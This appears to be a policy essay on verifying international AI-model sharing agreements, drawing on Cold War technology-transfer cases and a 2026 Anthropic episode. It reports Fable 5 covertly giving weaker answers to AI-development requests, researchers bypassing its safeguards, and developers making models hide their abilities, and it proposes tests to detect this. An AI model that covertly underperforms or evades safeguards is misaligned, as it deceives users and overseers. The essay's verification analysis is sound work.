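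At Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered to agree at once to a treaty committing the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev answered that he "could not take the President seriously". He said the United States would not give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that giving them the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution".

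Gorbachev had no missile shield to inspect, so he judged the American offer to share one by how the United States had handled less valuable technology. This test is sensible because a government that won't sell dairy equipment to its rival is unlikely to give it a missile shield. If the United States offered China its best AI model, the Chinese government could likewise judge the offer by whether the United States was willing to sell it chips.

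The talks failed the next day over a different point. The two leaders had nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years, but Gorbachev wanted SDI tests confined to the laboratory for that period, and Reagan refused. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, a Soviet record, Gorbachev says people in Moscow would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space. He preferred an immediate limit on US testing to the possibility that the United States would later share the technology.

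In *Reykjavik*, the historians Blanton and Savranskaya used records from both sides and concluded that Reagan was not bluffing when he offered to share the system. But they also found that no member of his cabinet believed the United States could or would share it. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, later wrote that military and intelligence officials would never have accepted open laboratories. So even if Gorbachev believed Reagan was sincere, he could still have been right to turn the offer down.

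Officials also narrowed the promise when they discussed what it meant. The US State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* from early 1987 records Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, remarking that the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some". Secretary of State George Shultz reminded his colleagues that the offer was to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology", and added that eliminating ballistic missiles would let the whole world share those benefits. On that reading, the United States could have kept its word without handing over any components.

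In February 1987 Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, described a problem that a state sharing AI would also face. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he considered a missile shield under international control, which an international commission could check by launching test missiles and watching the system intercept them. For the offer to be credible, he wrote, the Soviets would need some way to assure themselves that nobody had rigged the system. That would probably mean access to its computer programs and command functions, from which they could work out how to defeat it. Even the test launches would give them useful data.

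The United States never built the missile shield that Reagan described, and never shared one with the Soviet Union. The two countries did agree in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, under a treaty that let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles.

### Britain and the American bomb

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but by 1943 the American project was far larger. That August, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), whose preamble states that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Britain put its scientists into the American project and postponed building its own plants, which left it in much the same position as a recipient that stops its own frontier AI programme.

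In return it got a promise that the two countries would exchange information fully on scientific research. For the design and operation of large plants, however, they would make "ad hoc arrangements" that a joint committee had to approve, according to a memorandum published by the US State Department. The same memorandum quotes the two leaders' promise, made at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

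British scientists could check much of what they received because they helped to make it. About two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and came home knowing a lot about its design. They knew much less about the American plants that produced plutonium, where the written promise had been weakest.

Then Congress passed the McMahon Act, which Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It barred the government from giving most atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain. The wartime agreements were secret, and most of the legislators who voted for the act had never heard of them. After Roosevelt's death, American officials couldn't find their copy of the Hyde Park document, so the British had to send a photocopy. Someone had filed the American copy among the papers of Roosevelt's naval adviser, apparently because its code name for atomic energy,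 "tube alloys", sounded like ship's equipment.

Nobody needed to deceive Britain for this to happen. Roosevelt may have meant what he promised, but by then he was dead, Churchill was out of office, and Congress, which had promised nothing, made the decision. An AI-sharing deal signed only by a president would leave the recipient exposed in the same way. Even if Congress also approved the deal, a later Congress could change the law.

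Britain decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb alone. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Washington wanted closer cooperation among its allies. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July. The amended law reserved the most sensitive information for allies that had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons on their own. Britain regained access because its weapons programme met that condition.

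At a meeting that September, the Americans described nine of their warhead designs and the British described seven. The British could judge what they heard because they had built and tested weapons of their own, but they could not tell whether the Americans had withheld a better design. They had little reason to worry, because both countries were arming against the Soviet Union and Britain was not giving up its programme in exchange.

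The agreement is still in force. The case supports Stafford and Trager's point that a recipient that can return to the race is more likely to keep receiving technology, although a common enemy and the shock of Sputnik would also have encouraged the two governments to share.

### The sample bomb that China never received

The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one in a secret agreement of 15 October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had survived an attempt to remove him that June and wanted Mao Zedong's support.

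Much of the other aid did arrive. The Soviets supplied a research reactor and short-range missiles, and helped China start building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In July 1958 three Soviet weapons specialists lectured in Beijing on how a bomb works. But the Soviets never delivered the sample bomb. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to the Chinese that it would not send the sample or the data for now, citing the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the bomb had been packed and ready to leave when he decided to hold it back. If so, the Soviet Union had probably meant to keep the promise when it made it, and changed its mind as relations with Mao worsened and those with Washington improved.

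China could easily see that the bomb had not arrived, but it was harder to check the information that had. A Soviet specialist had given the Chinese a figure for the pressure inside a bomb as explosives squeeze its core. When Chinese physicists tried to reproduce the figure, they kept getting a different answer. They repeated the calculation nine times before Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist who joined them in 1961, showed that the Soviet figure was physically impossible because the explosives didn't contain enough energy to produce it. The Chinese couldn't tell whether the error was accidental or deliberate. They lost months checking the figure, and less able physicists might have used it unchecked.

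The Soviet Union withdrew its specialists from China in the summer of 1960, and many took their blueprints with them. The Chinese government did not publicly disclose the broken promise until August 1963, during a quarrel over the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, using uranium from the Lanzhou plant. It had named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

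The reactor, the plant and the training remained useful after the supplier withdrew. A recipient that holds a model's weights has the same advantage over one with only hosted access, because it can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws. But China's physicists had also continued their own work throughout, so the withdrawal delayed them but didn't stop them. A recipient that had closed its own programme as a condition of the deal would have been worse off.

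### Tanks and aircraft made for export

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept the best versions of its weapons for its own forces. Its Warsaw Pact allies often got slightly weaker versions, and buyers in the Middle East and elsewhere got weaker ones still. Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978, popularized the term "monkey model" for these weaker versions.

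The Soviet Union exported weaker versions of some of its weapons. It designed the MiG-23 fighter mainly to find targets at long range and attack them with radar-guided missiles. The MiG-23MS, which Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Libya received in the mid-1970s, looked and flew much like the original, but it had the radar of the older MiG-21 and could fire only short-range missiles. Soviet factories and their licensees also made export versions of the T-72 tank with weaker turret armour than the latest Soviet ones, and many buyers got older ammunition.

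The contracts did not promise these buyers the same equipment as the Soviet army, so supplying a downgraded tank did not necessarily breach them. Buyers could also test much of what they received. A pilot could measure the distance at which the radar detected another aircraft, and an engineer could drill into the armour, but they had no Soviet version for comparison. Outsiders got better comparisons as the Soviet bloc collapsed, for example when West Germany took over East Germany's weapons in 1990.

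In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks destroyed many Iraqi T-72s and lost very few of their own. Some Russian writers blamed the export model, which was partly fair because the Iraqi guns were firing outdated shells. But the Americans also had better night sights and much better-trained crews, and anyone who wanted to keep selling Russian tanks had an interest in claiming that the domestic version would have done better. Without a test of both versions under the same conditions, that claim is about as hard to check as a sharer's claim that the delivered model is its best.

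The Soviet Union wanted to stay ahead of its customers, but it also had reason to downgrade its arms exports because they could end up with its enemies. Israel captured Soviet equipment from Arab armies, and Egypt passed some of its MiG-23s to the United States after changing sides in the 1970s. A government that expects a weapon to reach its enemies will leave out the technology it most needs to protect. The same fear would tempt a state sharing AI to weaken the model it delivers, even if it had no wish to cheat the recipient, because model weights are far easier to copy than a fighter aircraft.

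### Crypto AG's cipher machines

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. It promised them privacy and used Switzerland's neutrality to win their trust. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. American codebreakers then helped design machines whose encryption they could break.

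A machine of this kind uses a secret key to generate a long stream of random-looking characters, which it mixes with the message. The receiver's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper who can't predict the stream can't read the message. In the rigged machines, the stream looked random but had hidden regularities, so a codebreaker who knew the design could recover the message with a powerful computer. Messages still arrived intact and looked like gibberish to anyone else, so a buyer who tested whether the machine worked would have found that it did.

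Finding the weakness took a mathematician who could study the design, and a few people came close. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer who had fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer hired the following year, designed a cipher so strong that American officials feared they couldn't read it, and the company built about 50 machines with it before managers intervened. Argentina grew suspicious in 1982, after the Falklands War. The company sent a mathematician who knew the secret, and Argentina kept buying after he said that the codebreakers had probably broken an old speech-scrambling device but that its main cipher machines were unbreakable.

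Inspecting a single machine could also mislead, because the company sold secure versions to some friendly governments and rigged ones to others. A Swiss expert could have taken a Swiss machine apart, found nothing wrong and sincerely recommended the brand to Iran. An AI sharer could mislead a recipient in the same way, by letting neutral experts examine one version of a model and giving the recipient another.

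Suspicion of the company became public gradually. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing of the owners. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. The company denied it and kept many of its customers. Proof came only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland published material from internal CIA and BND histories. The BND had sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA had remained an owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

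The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. They made their own ciphers, which cost more but didn't require them to trust a supplier. An AI recipient can't do the same without defeating the purpose of the deal, so it would have to look for hidden flaws directly, as Britain later tried to do with telecoms equipment from Huawei.

### The civilian GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the US military, which broadcasts an encrypted signal for its own use and an open one for everybody else. From March 1990 it deliberately made the open signal worse, under a policy called Selective Availability. A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 30 metres in a tenth of a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock error that small puts the receiver's estimate of its distance from the satellite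 off by 30 metres. The military introduced clock errors in a pattern that its own receivers could correct.

Unlike the owners of Crypto AG, the US government was open about degrading the civilian signal. It stated that civilian positions would be accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, and anybody could check this by leaving a receiver at a known position. Users soon began correcting the error as well, using fixed stations at known positions to calculate the current error and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard ran such stations along the American coast, cancelling the error that another part of the government had added. The military turned off the degradation during the Gulf War because it had too few military receivers and its troops were using civilian ones.

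Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, at the start of May 2000, and civilian GPS immediately became about ten times more accurate. The satellites could still degrade the signal, however, so users depended on a policy that a later president could quickly reverse. In September 2007 the Pentagon announced that the next generation of satellites, GPS III, would not have the function. This was a stronger assurance, because the function can't be added to satellites already in orbit. But the first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018, and older ones stayed in service alongside it.

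Ending the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals still left other countries dependent on the United States. When Clinton ended the policy, he noted that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. The European Union went ahead with its own system, Galileo, which began offering services in 2016, and China and Russia also run their own systems. Similarly, a recipient with hosted access to an AI model could ask the sharer to remove one means of degrading the service, but the sharer will have other means as long as the model stays on its computers.

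### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In the most recent case, which concerns AI, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking.

Fable also had a limit that its users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that when Fable detected a request about building advanced AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models, it deliberately gave a weaker answer. For hacking and biology, Fable openly passed the request to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, so somebody who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had only about a one in four chance of triggering it, and nothing in the answer would have revealed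 it. A foreign AI laboratory would have triggered it constantly, because so many of its requests would have been about building AI.

Users learned of the limit because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document about the model. Within hours of the release, researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

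Two days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

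Friendly governments got no special treatment. Canada had gained access to Mythos earlier that month and lost it with everybody else (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a single unnamed source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" (Stan 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain did not get the exemption. If a close ally that had helped to test the model's safeguards couldn't keep its access for a fortnight, a rival could hardly count on doing better.

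The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify some software flaws. Anthropic tested the technique and found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. (The company wanted its product back on sale, so its account is not a neutral one.)

The government restored access in stages. It first let more than 100 trusted US organisations use Mythos again, on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable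 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable became available worldwide again the next day. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when Mythos's foreign partners could use it again.

When users regained access to Fable 5, it had changed slightly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The service kept the same name, so a foreign user who didn't read the announcement could have attributed the weaker results to chance.

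Anthropic also committed to giving US officials expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to dedicating staff and computing power to joint work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw this as an attempt to avoid further delays to its releases. For a foreign recipient, it also means that American agencies will already have been using such a model when it comes out, even if nobody has broken a promise.

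### Inferior goods, hidden flaws and withdrawn supply

Reagan's shield was never delivered. In the other six cases, the recipient got goods worse than the supplier's own, got goods with a flaw it couldn't see, or lost its supply. Fable 5 appears twice in the table because its hidden limit and the June order were separate events.

| Problem | Case | What revealed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
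| Inferior goods | Soviet export weapons | Buyers' tests, later comparison with Soviet versions | Days for some defects, decades for others |
| Inferior goods | Civilian GPS | The US government's own announcement | No time |
| Hidden flaw | Crypto AG | Leaked intelligence histories | 50 years |
| Hidden flaw | Fable 5's limit on AI research | Anthropic's own disclosure | Hours |
| Withdrawn supply | Atomic cooperation with Britain | An act of Congress | 22 months from the Hyde Park promise |
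| Withdrawn supply | Sample bomb for China | A Soviet letter | 20 months |
| Withdrawn supply | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's public statement | Hours |

Withdrawal was easy to notice and did the most damage where the recipient had no alternative. Britain in 1946 and China in 1959 already knew that their supplier had stopped, so better inspectors would not have helped them. Both recovered because they had trained scientists and could build their own plants.

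Inferior goods were harder to judge. Buyers could measure what they had, but they could tell how far it fell short of the supplier's own version only by examining both. Ordinary use did not reveal hidden flaws. It took insiders to expose Crypto AG, and Fable's users knew of its limit only because the developer chose to publish it. A recipient therefore has good reason to want channels through which a sharer's engineers and officials could safely report cheating.

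None of the six cases involved a sharer that promised its best technology and secretly kept something better, which is the main fear in an AI-sharing deal. The Soviet Union kept better tanks for itself but hadn't promised to share them, and Crypto AG's owners lied about the quality of the machines they sold, not about what else they had.

The cases are also a poor guide to how often suppliers cheat, because they include only transfers that somebody found out about and wrote down. If the CIA's history of Crypto AG had stayed secret, the company would be known today as a Swiss firm that had faced some unproven accusations. Deceptions that nobody has discovered are missing from the sample. Honest transfers are under-represented because a delivery that arrives as described seldom makes news. The sharing of nuclear safety devices, for instance, gets far less attention than a broken promise about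 a bomb. These two gaps bias the sample in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

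## Writing a promise of "the best model" that can be checked

George Shultz could reduce Reagan's offer to "the benefits" of a missile shield because nobody had written down what the United States would hand over. A promise of "the best model" leaves a sharer the same freedom. Suppose a draft agreement reads:

> The sharer will give the recipient its best AI model.

Both governments could sign this and still disagree about which model it meant.

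### Best at what?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for Astra. A recipient that got Astra instead of Fable 5.2 would have a model that scores only slightly lower on the Capabilities Index but completes about half as many freelance projects to a professional standard.

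Both results can be right. For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected result of a model at any index score. A simple curve of this kind is

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the model's index score, m is the index score at which a model gets half the marks, and k sets how steep the curve is. The two Remote Labor Index results fit a curve with k at about 0.2 and m at about 176. With the same k, an easier and a harder test would give these results (an illustration, not Epoch's own curves):

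| Test | Model at 169 | Model at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (m = 150) | 98% | 99% |
| Hard (m = 176) | 20% | 40% |
| Very hard (m = 200) | 0.2% | 0.5% |

As Epoch AI notes, tests are poor at separating models when the scores are near 0% or 100%.

The ranking of the models can also change with the task and the scoring method. In Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 at automating business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. On a test of long office tasks, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 when graders use a checklist, but Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons of answers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed the earlier Fable 5.1 in software. A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026),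 a company that tests AI models, rated Astra's office work above its predecessor's for analysis but below it for presentation.

Whole indexes can also disagree. Epoch gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. On a competing index from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2, according to the software company Vellum. A sharer could therefore keep either model for itself and cite a respectable index on which the other was the best.

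Writing a minimum score into the agreement, such as 170, would not help much. Epoch AI's published score for Astra moved from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. The scale is a convention that sets two older models at 130 and 150, and Epoch AI may revisit those anchor points. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. A model that a military had trained only for hacking could therefore rank below the delivered model and still be the one the recipient most wanted to know about.

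A better draft goes field by field, even if that means delivering several models:

> For each field listed in an annex, such as mathematics, software or biology, the sharer will give the recipient the model that performs best in that field.

### Best on what date?

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the index's top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model six months old is about 7 points behind, and the 5-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress.

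But the top score moves in jumps. On 17 November 2025, the best model was about 3 points ahead of the best model from six months before. A year later, the six-month gap was about 12 points, because Fable 5.2 had just come out and scored about 6 points above the trend. Epoch had revised its scoring method in the meantime, but that changed scores by only about a point on average. A sharer could keep to the same six-month limit in both years and be four times as far ahead in the second.

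The pace of improvement can change. Before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the top score rose by only 6 points a year. A negotiator in 2023 would have expected a six-month lag to mean a gap of about 3 points. In a separate study, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability.

The agreement also has to fix when the clock starts. The public version of Mythos came less than three months after the restricted preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. If the clock starts at public release, the sharer gets those months free. If it starts when somebody first uses the model, it doesn't. The draft now needs a date:

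> The sharer will deliver each such model within 30 days after anyone first uses it.

### Identical weights, unequal capability

A recipient that confirms it has the right weights on the right day can still end up with less than the sharer has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos still share one set of weights, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

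The difference is in Fable's stricter safeguards, which are outside the weights. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. With Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests usually go to Opus 5.

How much a Fable user loses depends on the work. In Anthropic's early data from the launch of Fable 5 in June, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. But Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers set to block requests. The classifiers also catch harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) observed from Anthropic's figures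 that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of safeguards against hacking, although the tasks involved no hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model and mentions Fable separately only where the difference matters.

In June Anthropic was also planning a version for biologists, without the safeguards on biology and chemistry but with those on hacking. The same weights can therefore be offered with at least three levels of access. If the United States hosted Fable for China and gave its own agencies Mythos, it would be keeping a promise of identical weights while withholding the ability to hack from China. If it handed over the weights instead, the classifiers would only matter if China chose to run them.

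A sharer can have good reasons to keep a safeguard, especially against biological weapons. It should list that safeguard in the agreement, so that the recipient knows what it is not getting and can offer less in return.

Further training can change a model more than its version number suggests. Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as an upgrade to Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, but Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. An agreement that covered only "new models" would let a sharer withhold such upgrades.

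What a model can do also depends on its tools and computing power. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, working with specialist software, could match or beat skilled people at designing proteins. Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand helper agents on one job, which takes many chips. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so with the same weights the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies. Developers also tend to publish scores from the setting at which a model works longest on each problem. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $7.09 per task at that setting, which a recipient short of chips might be unable to afford.

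The draft therefore has to say what comes with the weights:

> The sharer will supply the tools and settings used to produce the model's published scores, and will list every safeguard that blocks or weakens its answers.

### Whose models count?

Between June and November 2026, first place on Epoch's index passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and back. Under a promise that covered only one of these companies, the recipient would at times have received the second-best American model. Such a promise would also leave out government-owned models, such as a company's model that an intelligence agency has trained further on secret data.

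Unfinished training runs are harder to write into an agreement. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy saved in the tenth week may already be better than the delivered model. If only finished models count, a sharer can avoid delivery by never declaring the run finished. If every saved copy counts, the sharer might owe the recipient a new model every few hours.

The agreement could instead count a model once somebody uses it, but developers use models well before they release them. Anthropic says that during testing before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Two days before that release, Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that an outside research system running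 on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008. A clause that exempted "testing" would let the sharer benefit from such work for months. The exemption has to be narrower:

> A model is in use once anyone relies on its output for any purpose other than testing that model.

### Four ways to write the promise

Negotiators could build the promise around any of four clauses.

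| Clause | What the sharer promises | What somebody must check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The delivered model has the same weights as a named model that the sharer uses | Whether the two sets of weights match |
| Equal test scores | The delivered model does as well as the sharer's best on agreed tests | Both models' scores under the same conditions |
| Maximum lag | The delivered model is at least as good as the sharer's best from a set number of months ago | Which models the sharer had on that earlier date |
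| Sharing what the sharer uses | The recipient gets any model that the sharer puts to use | Which models the sharer's government and companies rely on |

The most precise clause would promise identical weights. The two governments can check this by comparing model fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if any weight changes. But a match gives no information about safeguards, tools or other models, so a sharer could truthfully certify that the delivered model matched the named one while keeping a stronger model elsewhere.

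A clause requiring equal scores applies to what the model can do, so it can also cover tools and safeguards. Its weak point is the choice of tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. If the clause used that standard as a pass mark, all six would count as equal. A sharer with something to hide would favour tests this hard, or very easy ones. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, so tests named in a ten-year treaty would stop being useful long before it ended. The recipient also can't confirm from the scores that the sharer used its real best model in the comparison.

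If the promise sets a maximum lag, inspectors have to establish what the sharer had at some point in the past. Such a promise may be easier to sustain, because much of the evidence may be public by the time they check, as it was within three months for Mythos, and the sharer gains less by hiding an old model. But the lag is a loophole, because the sharer can exploit a new model before it has to share it. If the model can find the security holes in a power grid in its first week, a six-month limit lets the sharer use it for months before the recipient gets it.

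The promised lag also has to be shorter than the recipient's current lag. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI had passed in early March. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, in cybersecurity, the best model whose weights anyone can download was about as good as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Access with a six-month lag would therefore give China little at signing that it didn't already have. That access would be worth more later if China stopped training its own models.

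The clause requiring the sharer to share what it uses itself resembles two trade rules. The closer one is national treatment, under which a country may not treat imported goods worse than its own, because there too the comparison is with what a party gives itself. The other is the most-favoured-nation clause, under which a member of the World Trade Organization that cuts a tariff for one country must generally give all other members the same cut. An exporter can compare its tariff with what its competitors pay, so it doesn't have to work out the lowest tariff a government would accept.

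This clause covers the use of a model because a sharer gains little from withholding a model that nobody uses. Widespread use is also harder to hide, since it involves many people and leaves records. However, a sharer could exploit the clause's definitions. In a 1904 treaty with Switzerland, Germany lowered its duty on brown or dappled cattle that had spent at least a month each year grazing above 800 metres. Any country could in principle qualify, but Denmark and the Netherlands have no pastures that high. A sharer could similarly classify its best hacking model as a weapons system and argue that the agreement covers only AI models. It could also keep a finished model unused until a crisis, when delivery within 30 days would be too late.

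### Sample wording

Under the wording below, using a model is the main trigger for the duty to share it, and test scores determine which model is stronger. The wording also covers models held in reserve. A sharer that thinks a model is too dangerous to hand over can instead declare it (disclose that it exists) and leave it unused. At the recent pace of progress, the 30-day and 90-day limits amount to about 1 and 3.5 points on Epoch's index. Negotiators could choose other limits.

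1. The Sharer's models are all AI models that its government holds, or that any company or laboratory under its jurisdiction holds, for any purpose, including military ones. They include copies from unfinished training runs. An update to a model counts as a new model.

2. A model is in use from the day on which anyone relies on its output for any purpose other than testing that model. Research, software development and the training of other models are uses.

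3. If a model in use outperforms every delivered model in any field in Annex A, the Sharer shall deliver it within 30 days after its first use. The Sharer promises nothing in fields that Annex A omits.

4. If the Sharer has held such a model for 90 days without using it, it shall declare the model to the Recipient. It shall not use a declared model before delivering it.

5. With each model, the Sharer shall supply the tools and settings that produced its best test results. Only the safeguards in Annex B may block, weaken or redirect the model's answers, and the user shall receive a notice each time one does.

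6. Annex C sets the amount of computing power that the Recipient may buy or rent to run delivered models.

7. A joint committee shall choose the tests for each field and apply them to all models under equal conditions. It shall replace any test on which the best model scores above 90% or below 10%.

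## Testing the model that arrives

Suppose the two governments have signed an agreement like the sample above, and the first delivery is due. If the sharer hands over the weights, the recipient can do nearly all its checking alone, on its own computers. If the sharer hosts the model, the recipient sees only the model's answers, and to check them properly it needs something more from the sharer or has to trust someone else.

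### With the weights in hand

The recipient first confirms that it has the right file. Before delivery, the sharer writes the declared model's fingerprint, a code that a hash function computes from the weights, into the agreement. The recipient's engineers run the delivered weights through the same function and compare the two codes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code.

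The fingerprint will not match if the sharer stores the weights with fewer digits or splits them into files in a different order, even though the model may behave almost identically. The agreement should also specify the file format. A match shows only that the sharer delivered the model it declared, which could be a mediocre one.

To find out next how good the model is, the recipient should be able to reproduce the sharer's published scores with the tools and settings that come with the weights. If it can't, the sharer has left something out or overstated the results. But published test questions may have been in the model's training data, so the recipient also needs problems that the sharer has never seen, such as software faults that the recipient's own programmers have already fixed. It can run these tests on computers with no outside connection and use them again on the next delivery.

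A private test has to be fairly large. If a model's true success rate is 75%, then 19 times in 20 its score on n questions will be within

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

of that rate. That is 8.5 percentage points for 100 questions and 2.7 points for 1,000. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are 0.7 points apart on the test of scientific research mentioned earlier, and telling two such models apart would take at least 29,000 questions for each. A few hundred questions can expose a model that is a generation behind, but not one that the sharer has slightly weakened.

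A developer can make a model show less ability than it has or hide unwanted behaviour, and tests may miss this. A recipient that holds the weights can also train the model further and see how it responds. It might collect 2,000 solved problems in each of several fields, train a copy of the model on 1,500 from each field and test it on the rest. It can compare the gains with those of models whose history it knows, such as its own. Gains similar to theirs are mildly reassuring. If a little training lifts the chemistry score by 30 points and the physics score by 2, the model probably had more ability in chemistry than it first showed. This evidence is rough because there is no agreed figure for how much a frontier model should gain.

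The engineers should keep an untouched copy of the model, because training it in one field affects its output in others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a small Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight models, on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, its continuations of Wikipedia passages had changed enough for a statistical test to detect the difference more than half the time.

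### What can change behind a hosted connection

With hosted access, the recipient has no file to fingerprint. It can still test the model on its private questions, but the sharer sees those questions and can swap the model after the tests.

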